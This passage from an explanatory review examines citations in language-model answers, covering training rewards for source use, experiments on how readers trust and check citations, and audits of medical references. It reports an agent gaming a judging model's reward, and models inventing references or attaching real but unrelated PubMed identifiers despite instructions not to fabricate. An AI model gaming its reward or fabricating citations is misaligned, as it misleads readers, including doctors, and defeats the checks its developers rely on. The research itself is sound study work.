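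With no sources, GPT-4.1 scored 48.6%, about the same as with the best sources. Six of the seven models did at least slightly better with no sources than with all of them. The sources clearly affected the answers, but much of the effect was harmful. The experiment may overstate the value of the selected sources, because the researchers needed to know the correct answers to select those sources.

### Rewarding models for using their sources

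If rewarding correct answers does not improve citations, developers could reward the use of sources directly. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this for search agents with a method named VERITAS, after noticing that some agents barely used what they found. One version of Search-R1 often started its next search without reasoning about the documents it had just retrieved.

VERITAS adds two small rewards to the usual one for a correct answer. The first depends on whether the reasoning after a search draws on the retrieved text. The second depends on whether the final answer appears in the reasoning just before it. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the results were:

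| Measure | Search-R1 | With VERITAS |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning is based on the retrieved text | 0.608 | 0.693 |
| Answer appears in the preceding reasoning | 0.808 | 0.870 |
| Correct answers | 0.431 | 0.445 |

The second reward added little, since a version with only the first one scored 0.697, 0.869 and 0.447.

These gains are not evidence of the kind of influence that the removal tests measure. A judging model scored the first measure by comparing the reasoning with the retrieved text, and a text search scored the second. Both measures would count it as a success if an agent already remembered a fact, found it in a document and restated it in its reasoning. Xu and colleagues also used the same judging model to train and evaluate the agent. The judging model agreed with a human on 91 of 100 examples, but training may have taught the agent to exploit the judging model's errors.

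They saw signs of such gaming. When they applied the first reward from the start of training, its score rose to 0.766, but accuracy was only 0.433. They therefore trained the agent on answer correctness alone at first, then phased in the new rewards. This lowered the score for the use of sources but improved the answers.

Gao and colleagues' medical study tried a reward that needs no separate judge for each citation. It is based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about its next token:

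H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the probability of each possible token v. If one token is almost certain, H is close to zero. Gao and colleagues averaged H over the text that a model wrote for each citation. The sources that appeared most often in correct answers had lower entropy in all four models they examined, though the differences ranged from only 0.003 to 0.043.

The method samples several answers to the same question. It then adjusts the reward of each incorrect answer according to its citations, favouring those that also appear in correct answers with low entropy. With this reward, a Qwen3 model averaged 59.9% on four sets of questions, compared with 58.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The method may therefore help a model choose more useful sources. But low entropy shows that the model was confident in its wording, and it might be most confident about facts it already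 knew. The reward could then favour sources that merely confirm those facts.

Khan and Bhuyan propose building the planting test into training and penalising a model whenever its marker follows the pasted words, but they have not trained a model this way. Their method would base the reward on how the model behaves under intervention, which neither VERITAS nor the entropy reward does. If the words always appeared at the end of a passage, a model could learn to ignore passage endings, so a developer would at least need to vary their position. The penalty also applies only to the marker, so a model could avoid it completely while still writing its answers from memory.

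## Experiments on how readers trust and check citations

A citation marker may lead a reader to trust a step more, or to open the source and discover a mistake. Some experiments ask people how much they trust an answer and others count how often they open sources, but only those that record whether people accept wrong answers measure over-reliance directly.

### Trust in answers with valid and random citations

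For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people through Prolific, an online panel for research studies. Each participant entered ten questions of their own choice on a website. The site sent the questions to GPT-4, cut each answer to three sentences, and asked the participant to rate their trust in it from 1 to 10.

Each participant saw answers with zero, one or five citations. The site searched Google for the finished answer and cited the top result or the top five, so the citations applied to the whole answer rather than to any one step. Some participants instead saw random citations, whose web addresses came from earlier participants' questions. Participants could see the address by moving the mouse over the citation marker.

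Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both increases over no citations were statistically significant, but the difference between one citation and five was not.

After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones, but still 0.13 points higher than with no citations. They concluded that citations raise trust even when they are random.

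The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The standard error of each estimate is about 0.09, so a difference of 0.13 could easily be due to chance. The paper directly compares random citations with none only when participants had checked the random citations. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, not significantly different from 7.73. The analysis also treats the ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes all these results look more certain than they are.

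A much larger experiment gives better evidence that bad citations can raise trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults text from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, including gun control and adult vaccines. Reference links raised participants' trust in the text and their willingness to share it. Broken, invalid or made-up links raised both about as much as valid links did. The increase was larger among people with less education.

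The two experiments' results on bad citations may differ because the experiments used different kinds. A made-up reference can look relevant, but a web address taken from an unrelated question immediately looks out of place.

Source labels do not always have much effect on how accurate readers think an answer is. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots had source icons under the answer, some had a label showing the chatbot's confidence, and some had neither. Participants rated the accuracy of answers with source icons at 3.79 out of 5 on average, but ratings did not differ significantly between any two displays after correction for the number of comparisons. Participants could not open the sources, so the experiment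 tested only the effect of seeing the icons.

Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On average, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and of wrong answers at 3.63. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times the correct one. After Warren and colleagues revealed whether the answer was correct, the display no longer had a significant effect on trust.

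### How often readers open the sources

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%. An answer counted as checked if the participant moved the mouse over a citation marker, which revealed only a web address. The address can show that a source is irrelevant, but not whether a relevant page supports the answer.

Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 checked at least one. The share was 58% among those who saw five citations per answer and 25% among those who saw one. Adding citations therefore led more participants to check them but did not significantly increase trust.

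Two other studies counted clicks. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people a list of three links under some answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) observed 12 students using nine chatbots.

| Study | What counted as checking | How often it happened |
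|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Mouse over a marker | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Kim and colleagues | Click on at least one link | 25.8% of answers with sources |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Mouse over a reference, or click on it | Under 25% on every chatbot |

ChatGPT had the highest rates in the student study, at about 22% for mouse movements and 12% for clicks. Ouyang and Narechania had asked the students to judge whether the answers were accurate, yet the students did little checking. The rates are rough because the study had only 12 students.

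People also differ widely in how often they check sources, which an average doesn't show. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked every time they could. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and the click rate was 63.8%. People may check more when a researcher is watching.

People report checking more than this. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least once a month, and only 39 said they never verified its answers. The most common methods included searching online and reviewing the chatbot's own sources. Click counts miss online searches, but people may also overstate how often they check. In a separate interview, one user admitted they would probably not look at a source properly if they were in a rush.

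Ding and colleagues found that participants gave lower trust ratings to answers they had checked. This does not show that checking lowered their trust, because they may have checked answers they already doubted, or a difficult question may have caused both the doubt and the checking. Li and Aral, by contrast, found that people with more trust in AI search clicked more and spent less time evaluating the results.

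A bad citation also did not make people noticeably more cautious afterwards. Ding and colleagues compared trust ratings before and after a participant checked a random citation, and found no significant drop in trust on the next few answers.

### When sources reduced over-reliance

Kim and colleagues measured whether people act on a wrong answer, which trust ratings do not show. They asked each participant eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional AI answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with a list of three links, some with both and some with neither.

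The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI:

| AI's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Adding sources to a bare answer reduced participants' agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised their agreement with right answers by about 6 points. The increase was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was. Sources therefore helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

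Sources helped less when the answer also contained an explanation, as most cited answers do. Adding sources to a wrong explanation reduced agreement from 82.8% to 76.9%. Participants accepted wrong answers with both an explanation and sources almost as often as wrong answers with neither.

Sources also made participants more confident in their own final answers, even when the AI was wrong. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. A participant's final answer could differ from the AI's.

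When the AI was wrong, opening a source seems to have helped participants, though they still usually answered incorrectly. They were right 37.0% of the time if they had clicked on a source, 24.2% if they had sources but didn't open them, and 19.5% if they had no sources. People who chose to click may have been more careful, so what they read may not explain the whole difference.

The sources in this experiment were unusually good. Kim and colleagues took them from the AI search engine Perplexity and found them all real and relevant, and mostly accurate. When the AI gave a wrong answer, a participant could often find the right one by opening a link. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected the AI's answer when the sources contradicted it. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or worthless links might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

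Some people also mistake cited sources for an account of how the model reached its answer. One participant in the think-aloud study, who knew a lot about language models, took the citation to imply that the information came from that source. But the planting tests showed that a model may attach a citation marker to whichever passage shares words with its answer.

### When a source seems to support a wrong answer

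A source can also make a wrong answer more convincing to an expert. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone. After each question, they saw an AI system's answer and its cited sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

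The system improved their average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. What they did when they disagreed with the system depended heavily on whether they thought its sources supported it:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
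| AI wrong, physician right at first: kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Perceived support was a useful signal overall. In the disagreements covered by the table, the AI was right in 121 of 144 cases when a source seemed to support its answer, and in 50 of 75 cases when none did. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

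Chanda and colleagues had no condition without citations, so they can't show that the citations caused these changes of mind. A physician who found the AI's answer convincing may also have judged its sources more favourably. The most worrying result is based on only 48 decisions, and the percentages could be quite different in a larger study.

Still, these specialists had to judge every citation before giving a final answer, so they checked far more than most readers do. Step 4 of the kidney answer could mislead a doctor in the same way, because Source 2 would seem to confirm the halved dose.

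### Highlighted facts in step-by-step answers

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) studied references attached to parts of a model's reasoning. In their method, Highlighted Chain of Thought, the model first repeats the question with numbered tags around the important facts. It then writes its reasoning with matching tags around the words that use those facts, and the interface shows the tags as coloured highlights.

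These references point to facts in the question, not to retrieved documents. In the kidney answer, the method could link the rate of 38 in step 3 to the user's question, but it would not link steps 1 and 2 to their sources. Some test questions, however, included a passage to read, which makes the task more like checking an answer against a source.

In the study, 63 students each judged whether ten answers were right or wrong. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw answers with highlights, and the other saw the same kind of answers with the tags removed. Students had two minutes for each answer and could not use scratch paper or outside resources.

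| Result | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Right answers that students judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers that students judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights made students about a quarter faster, but students also accepted 45% of wrong answers instead of 28%. The results varied widely between students. If the two groups were about the same size, the improvement in students' accuracy at judging right answers is smaller than its standard error and may be due to chance. The decline in their accuracy on wrong answers is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

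The scoring rule may have exaggerated both differences. If a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded the verdict as "wrong". This verdict counted as correct when the answer was wrong and as a mistake when the answer was right. The group without highlights was slower and so probably ran out of time more often.

Accurate highlights can mislead. In one example, the question was how many field goals a kicker made in the fourth quarter of a football game. The model highlighted kicks from 46 and 19 yards and answered two, but overlooked a third from 37 yards at the end of the passage. The two highlighted facts were correct, and nothing drew the reader's attention to the third kick.

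Whether highlights improve a reader's judgements overall depends on how often the model is right. Nguyen and colleagues estimate the share of correct judgements as

P = M × H_right + (1 − M) × H_wrong,

where M is the share of the model's answers that are right. H_right and H_wrong are the shares of right and wrong answers that people judge correctly. Using the results above, the difference that highlights make is

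0.057 × M − 0.174 × (1 − M).

This is positive only when M is above about 75%. The table applies the formula to models of different accuracy:

| Model's accuracy | Correct judgements with highlights | Correct judgements without | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000, with highlights | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.7% | 75.5% | 226 | 139 |
| 75% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 113 | 69 |
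| 90% | 81.5% | 78.2% | 45 | 28 |
| 99% | 84.2% | 78.8% | 5 | 3 |

Nguyen and colleagues applied the formula to 17 sets of test questions and estimated that highlights would improve the accuracy of people's judgements by an average of 3.3 points, since the models were right at least 80% of the time on most sets. On SpartQA, where the models were right between 59% and 72% of the time, they used the formula to predict that highlights would make people's judgements less accurate.

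The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. With a model that is right 90% of the time, highlights would lead readers to reject about 51 fewer right answers per 1,000 but accept about 17 more wrong ones. The highlights would do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as rejecting a right one. That seems likely for a drug dose, because a doctor who rejects a right answer can still look the dose up, but accepting a wrong one may harm a patient.

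With a model that is right 99% of the time, the harm would outweigh the benefit only if accepting a wrong answer were about 32 times as bad. This assumes that people judge answers equally well however often the model is wrong. They may become less alert when errors are rare, and the highlights would then be less useful in practice than they look in the table.

### Whether people prefer answers with more citations

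Developers often ask people to choose between two answers and use their votes to compare or train models. If people prefer answers with more citations, whether or not the citations support the claims, training on their votes could teach models to add useless citations.

*Search Arena* (2025) found that people voting on answers from models that search the web preferred answers with more citations, including irrelevant ones. A statistical model of the votes estimated an effect of 0.29 for citations that supported the text and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, where a positive number means that people preferred answers with more citations of that type. Citations that contradicted the text had no significant effect in either direction. Many of the irrelevant citations were hard to spot, because the source was on a related topic or the answer differed only subtly from it.

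Researchers voting on scientific answers behaved differently. *SciArena* (2025) reports that its voters clearly preferred relevant citations that were attached to the right content. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, then analysed 12,249 of these votes, which came from 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as

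D = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that point to source *i*. Four markers that all point to one source give a diversity of 0, and four markers that point to four sources give 2. The three markers in the kidney answer point to two sources, which gives 0.92.

The researchers preferred answers with fewer but more varied citations. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in diversity raised it by 1.8 points. Hou and colleagues found the same two preferences in a separate set of 169 comparisons by people with PhD-level expertise, who also rated answers lower when the in-text citations did not match the reference list.

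Expertise and access to the sources could explain why these voters were less impressed by extra citations. The difference may also be partly due to the statistical analysis, since Hou and colleagues adjusted for the length and content of the answers and the diversity of their sources. Neither dataset's votes show how often people opened the sources.

Replacing human voters with language models would not solve the problem. The four models that Hou and colleagues tested preferred diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points, even though the models could not open the sources. A developer who trained a model on these models' votes could end up rewarding the appearance of varied evidence.

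### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they measured different things. A person can trust cited answers more on average and still reject one that its source contradicts. Kim and colleagues found something similar. Sources made participants more confident but less likely to agree with wrong answers.

The content of the sources matters too. In Kim and colleagues' study, the sources could usually show that an answer was wrong, while in the dermatology study, the harm came from sources that seemed to support a wrong answer. The highlights in Nguyen and colleagues' study pointed to real facts in the question, but the mistake was often in what the model left out or how it used those facts, so checking only the highlighted facts would not have revealed it.

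Whether citation markers reduce over-reliance also depends on how many readers open the sources. As an invented example, suppose that opening a source makes a reader 40 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer, while seeing the markers makes everyone else slightly more likely to accept it. If 10% of readers open the source, the markers reduce over-reliance overall only if the increase among the other readers is below about 4 points. If 25% open it, the limit is about 13 points. The same markers could therefore help careful readers and harm a less careful audience.

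When the model's answer was wrong, participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment who left the sources closed did slightly better than those who had no sources. So unopened citations don't always increase over-reliance, even though they can increase trust.

### The missing test of step-level markers

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether step-level citations help, by giving readers the same answer once with a marker on each step and once with a plain source list. Kim and colleagues compared a source list with no sources, and Nguyen and colleagues compared highlighted reasoning with plain reasoning. Ding and colleagues used numbered markers but attached them to the whole answer.

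The closest study is *Attribution Gradients*, which tested citations that readers can expand in stages to see more of the evidence. Participants who used them wrote substantially better revisions of AI-generated claims than those who used a tool for chatting with papers, with about the same effort. However, the two tools differed in many ways, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from linking each claim to its own source.

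The eight chatbot users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed tended to prefer sources linked to specific claims, with excerpts showing the relevant text. But the students who saw highlights checked answers faster and also found wrong answers more convincing.

A direct test would keep the words and sources the same and change only the position of the markers. It should include at least two kinds of wrong answer, one in which a source contradicts a factual step and one, like the kidney answer, in which the facts are right but the conclusion does not follow. Step-level markers might well help readers catch the first kind of error by showing them where to look, but do little for the second or even make it harder to catch. Averaging results across the two kinds could hide both effects.

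Such a test need not be very large. Researchers would need about 360 independent judgements of wrong answers for each layout to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 68% to 58%. To detect a difference of this size for both kinds of error, they would need that many per layout for each kind.

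## Audits of medical answers

Most readers don't open the sources cited in an answer, so several research teams have examined them. In medicine, some teams have checked whether the references exist, some whether they support the statements in the answer, and some how much of the relevant evidence the answer covers. The same system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Checking every statement against every source

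Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, introduced SourceCheckup, an automatic audit of medical answers. *Nature Communications* published a later version in 2025. For the preprint, they collected answers from five models in January 2024, all of them now old. The audit has four stages:

1. GPT-4 writes a question from a web page. Wu and colleagues used 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic (written for patients), UpToDate (written for doctors) and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice.
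2. The model under test answers the question and lists its web sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into single medical statements.
4. Software downloads the sources, and GPT-4 checks every statement against every source.

In one example, an answer includes the claim that 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women with a certain gene variant develop iron overload disease. GPT-4 splits this into two statements, because a source might contain only one of the figures. Each statement is compared with each source, so an answer with three statements and two sources needs six comparisons. A statement counts as supported if at least one source supports it.

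Wu and colleagues checked GPT-4's extraction of statements and its judgments of sources against doctors. One doctor found that all 330 statements in a sample appeared in the original answers, and that GPT-4 had missed only six others. Three doctors then judged whether the source supported the statement in 284 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88.0% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85.2% of the time. But a majority verdict is easier to match than a single doctor's opinion. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors about as often as they agreed with each other (81% to 88% of the time, compared with 83% to 88%).

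| Model | Links that worked | Statements with support | Answers with support for every statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

Search almost eliminated dead links, but three statements in ten still lacked support. Doctors reviewed 110 of the pairs that the audit had rejected for GPT-4 with search, and agreed with the rejection in 105 cases. Some statements lacked support because this model gave no sources in more than 20% of its answers, even though the prompt asked for them. More than two thirds of the answers with sources had support for every statement.

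Unsupported statements also clustered in particular answers. GPT-4 with search made about six statements per answer. If each statement had an independent 69.4% chance of being supported, about 11% of six-statement answers would have been fully supported, compared with the actual 54%. A reader who finds one unsupported statement therefore has some reason to doubt the rest of that answer.

The sources cited by GPT-4 with search fully supported close to 80% of its answers to the Mayo Clinic questions, but only around 30% of its answers to the Reddit questions, which are probably the closest to what patients ask. For the four models without search, a working link was weak evidence that the source supported the answer. Between 44% and 68% of their working links supported no statement in the answer, compared with 4% for GPT-4 with search.

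SourceCheckup passes a statement if any of the answer's sources supports it, even if the statement's own marker points to a different source. If the kidney answer cited the trial for step 1 and the handbook for step 2, both steps would still pass. Wu and colleagues chose this rule because some models put a footnote after each statement and others list links at the end of a paragraph. The rule can also be too strict, since a statement that needs two sources together fails when GPT-4 compares it with each one separately.

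### Wrong details and invented references in 2026

Newer models still get references wrong, although the 2026 audits of specialist medical topics mainly check bibliographic details. In February and March 2026, five medical students each put 70 questions from orthopaedic guidelines to the paid version of ChatGPT-5. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, report that the 350 answers contained 2,736 references. They classed 7.1% as fabricated, a category that also included real studies missing from PubMed. Only 49.3% matched PubMed on all seven details, which included the title, authors, pages and PubMed identifier (a paper's unique number in PubMed). The other 44% or so had at least one mistake. Only 28 of the 350 answers had entirely correct references.

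ChatGPT-5 sometimes merged the titles of two similar studies or gave an identifier with one wrong digit. When it named the wrong journal, it often gave the wrong volume and pages as well. Web search was available, but Bernstein and colleagues did not record when the system used it, so it is unclear whether the errors came from memory or from search.

They call 49.3% an upper bound on the reliability of the citations, because they did not check whether the cited papers supported the claims. The share of citations that support their claims could still be higher, since a reference with the wrong page number can lead a reader to a paper that justifies the claim.

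In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested three models with search switched off. In March 2026 they asked each model for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with strokes and other brain conditions. Two specialists checked all 300 references without knowing which model had written them. They found errors in 55.0% of the references and could not find the cited publication for 28.3%. The share of invented references was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4, although every model's prompt included an instruction not to fabricate.

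The rate of invented references could differ greatly between topics. Grok-4 invented none of its ten references on raised pressure in the skull, but nine of its ten on a complication of bleeding around the brain. Ten references per topic give only a rough rate, but a list of real references on one topic clearly doesn't guarantee the same on another.

Seifi and Seyfi report that about 45% of the references without an identifier were invented, compared with 20% of those with one. A missing identifier is therefore a warning sign, but the presence of one is only weak evidence that a reference is real. Three of the invented references had a working identifier, so a program that tested only the identifier would have accepted them.

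### Identifiers from memory

A working identifier can also lead to a real paper on an unrelated subject. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, using 36 written patient cases. The cases covered three pairs of nerve and muscle diseases that doctors easily confuse, such as myasthenia gravis and Lambert-Eaton syndrome. Confusing those two can lead to the wrong immune treatment.

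Four models answered without any request for citations, and none gave a relevant PubMed identifier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 89 references by author and year instead. One of these, "Wolfe et al., 2016", returns more than 600 papers in a PubMed search. Ahmed and colleagues then told three models to cite an identifier for every clinical claim, still without search:

| Model | Identifiers given | Right field | Real paper, wrong field | No such paper |
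|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 15.3% | 78.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 11.8% | 79.8% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 163 | 10.4% | 82.8% | 6.7% |

More than 90% of these identifiers would pass a check that the paper exists. PubMed has tens of millions of numbered records, so even a guessed number often belongs to a real paper. Ahmed and colleagues consider such a citation worse than none, because a doctor who looks up the number finds a real paper and may not notice that it is about another disease.

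The 15.3% figure mostly measures how accurately a model reproduces papers' identifying numbers, and a model may get a paper's title and authors right but its number wrong. Most of the references GPT-5.5 gave from memory passed Mobini and colleagues' check of titles and authors. In the orthopaedic audit, ChatGPT-5 got the identifier wrong more often than any other detail.

The test of relevance was also crude. Software looked for any of 30 disease terms, mainly in the paper's title. It could reject a useful paper on the side effects of steroids and accept one that covered the right disease but had nothing to do with the claim.

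### A graph that supplies the identifiers

Ahmed and colleagues' own system, HEG-TKG, gives the model the identifiers along with the facts. It uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a link between two things, for example "Duchenne muscular dystrophy" and "corticosteroids" joined by "treated with". It works as follows:

1. Scripts extract basic facts from curated references and clinical guidelines.
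2. Two language models read PubMed abstracts and extract more facts, each with a quotation and the paper's identifier.
3. Software merges duplicates, turns phrases such as "late teens" into age ranges, and grades each fact. Gold facts come from the curated references, silver facts have the agreement of at least two models or two papers, and bronze facts come from one model reading one paper.
4. For each case, a database query retrieves the relevant facts. GPT-4.1 writes the answer, with instructions to keep the identifiers and grades attached.

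For a four-year-old boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the resulting answer puts Gowers' sign (using the hands to push up from the floor) at three to five years of age and loss of the ability to walk at around eleven. Each milestone has its own identifier and grade, a form of step-level citation that a doctor could use to plan check-ups.

All 203 identifiers in the system's answers existed and passed the relevance test. Both results were likely, because the model copies identifiers from its input, and the papers came from searches for these same diseases, so nearly any of them would contain one of the disease terms. At least one paper should not have passed. A neurologist noticed that a claim about recovery from Guillain-Barré syndrome cited a paper on myasthenia gravis of the eye muscles, which was graded gold.

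### How many claims have support

In the paper's abstract, Ahmed and colleagues report 99% "claim-support agreement" for HEG-TKG. To get this figure, they sampled 200 pairs of a claim and its cited paper, and GPT-4.1 compared each claim with the paper's abstract:

| Verdict | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The abstract supports the claim | 106 | 53% |
| The abstract neither supports nor contradicts it | 92 | 46% |
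| The abstract contradicts it | 2 | 1% |

The 99% is the sum of the first two rows, so it includes every case in which the abstract did not contradict the claim. Step 4 of the kidney answer would count towards it, because a trial in patients below 30 does not contradict halving the dose at 38. Many citations to irrelevant papers would count too. One of the neurologists who rated the answers had separately flagged two of the sampled papers as poor matches, and GPT-4.1 put all seven appearances of those papers in the middle row.

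The 53% figure is closer to a measure of support. It may be too low, because the full papers contain details that their abstracts leave out. The abstracts supported none of the seven gold citations in the sample, and five of those were to the same care guideline, whose abstract mostly describes how the guideline is organised. But GPT-4.1 both wrote and judged the answers, and doctors did not systematically check its verdicts.

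Only about 37% of the claims in HEG-TKG's answers had a marker. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the others are just as verifiable, since the system stores every fact it gave the model for each case. But a doctor checking an unmarked claim would have to search a long list of facts and papers, as with a bare source list at the end of an answer.

The stored list may not contain the claim's source, either. The paper describes the answers as coming entirely from the retrieved evidence, but under the prompt in its supplement, GPT-4.1 "MAY -- and SHOULD" add its own clinical expertise. The model was supposed to introduce such additions with the word "Clinically", which helps only if it does so consistently.

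The paper's example of an unmarked claim combines two cited facts to tell the diseases apart. In a differential diagnosis, an inference step like this is often the claim the doctor most needs to check. If the sample is typical, only about a fifth of all claims (37% × 53%) probably had a marker leading to an abstract that directly supported them.

### The comparison with plain text

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that traceability requires a graph, because a second system with overlapping sources produced no verifiable citations. For each case, that system gave GPT-4.1 ten 500-character passages from the reference works and PubMed abstracts, without identifiers. The prompt's instruction was to name the source "where possible", in phrases such as "per GeneReviews", whereas the instruction for HEG-TKG was to preserve the identifier tags.

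The model could hardly copy identifiers it never received. A fair test would attach an identifier to each passage and ask the model to cite it. MedCite and many other systems already cite retrieved text in roughly this way without a graph. The zero score therefore does not show that citation requires the graph, though the graph may help in other ways, such as combining facts from several papers or ordering them by age.

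The paper's main measure has a further weakness. For each case, it defines the provenance gap as

gap = max(coverage − cited share × reliability, 0),

where coverage is the share of expected clinical points that the answer mentions, and the cited share is the share of its claims with a verifiable identifier. Reliability is a constant that Ahmed and colleagues set at 0.97 for HEG-TKG. The average gap was 0.366 for HEG-TKG, 0.688 for the plain-text system and 0.743 for GPT-4.1 alone. A smaller gap is supposed to be better, but an answer that mentions none of the expected points has a gap of zero. The plain-text system beat GPT-4.1 alone only because it covered less, since both had a cited share of zero.

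### Ratings by neurologists and by models

Three neurologists at one German hospital rated answers from HEG-TKG and from GPT-4.1 alone on a five-point scale, without knowing which system had written them. They rated HEG-TKG's answers as easier to verify:

| Rater | Answers rated for verifiability | GPT-4.1 alone | HEG-TKG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior neurologist | 35 | 2.35 | 4.00 |
| First-year trainee | 72 | 3.03 | 3.69 |
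| Neuromuscular specialist | 11 | 2.50 | 3.80 |

All three differences were statistically significant. But the raters could see which answers had identifiers, and the comparison answers had almost none, so these ratings mainly confirm that doctors notice and value citations. The specialist had also helped write the cases. HEG-TKG was rated slightly higher for completeness and for safety when used by a non-specialist, but these differences were not significant. The trainee marked the system down for citing facts that any specialist knows, which suggests that citations for such facts are more useful to a general practitioner.

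Models did much worse as judges. Ahmed and colleagues asked three models to rate the same quality, first with only the answer to go on and then with a report on which identifiers PubMed contained and what the papers were about. The average scores were:

| System | Without the report | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| HEG-TKG | 4.59 | 4.65 |
| Plain-text system | 4.58 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 4.34 | 1.38 |

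Without the report, the judges agreed with one another no better than chance. Ahmed and colleagues interpret this as a failure to detect fabricated citations. But the answers from GPT-4.1 alone contained only two identifiers across all 36 cases, so the judges mostly failed to notice that citations were missing. With the report, they had little left to judge. The judges were also inexpensive older models, and a current model that could search PubMed might do better.

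### False facts in the graph

Ahmed and colleagues also put 15 false statements into the evidence that HEG-TKG gave to GPT-4.1. The answer stayed correct in 12 cases, mixed true and false information in one, and repeated the error in two, both about treatment. One of these two answers advised against corticosteroids for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, for which they are standard care.

The 12 correct answers are reassuring about safety but less so about faithfulness, because the model did not follow the evidence it was given. It may have relied on its training or on other facts from the graph. GPT-4.1 was more inclined to follow retrieved text in Gao and colleagues' medical study, possibly because the false statements in this test were mixed with many true ones.

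Ahmed and colleagues count all 15 errors as detectable because a doctor could trace each one to its citation, but they do not report testing whether doctors would. A doctor who knows the standard treatment might well look up a warning against it, but a non-specialist could see an identifier next to the warning and accept it.

### Accurate references for a wrong diagnosis

DeepRare covers far more diseases than HEG-TKG and searches for evidence as it works. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in February 2026) describes the system, in which several language-model components share more than 40 tools and databases. DeepRare takes a description of the patient, a standardised list of symptoms or the results of genetic tests. It returns a ranked list of possible diseases and links the reasoning for each to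 research papers, case reports and rare-disease databases.

DeepRare ranked the correct disease first for an average of 57.18% of patients when working from symptom lists, about 24 percentage points more than the next best method. When it also had genetic data, it ranked the correct disease first for 69.1% of 168 patients, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser, an established program. These are strong results for diseases that often take years to diagnose, but the first suggestion was still wrong for roughly three to four patients in ten.

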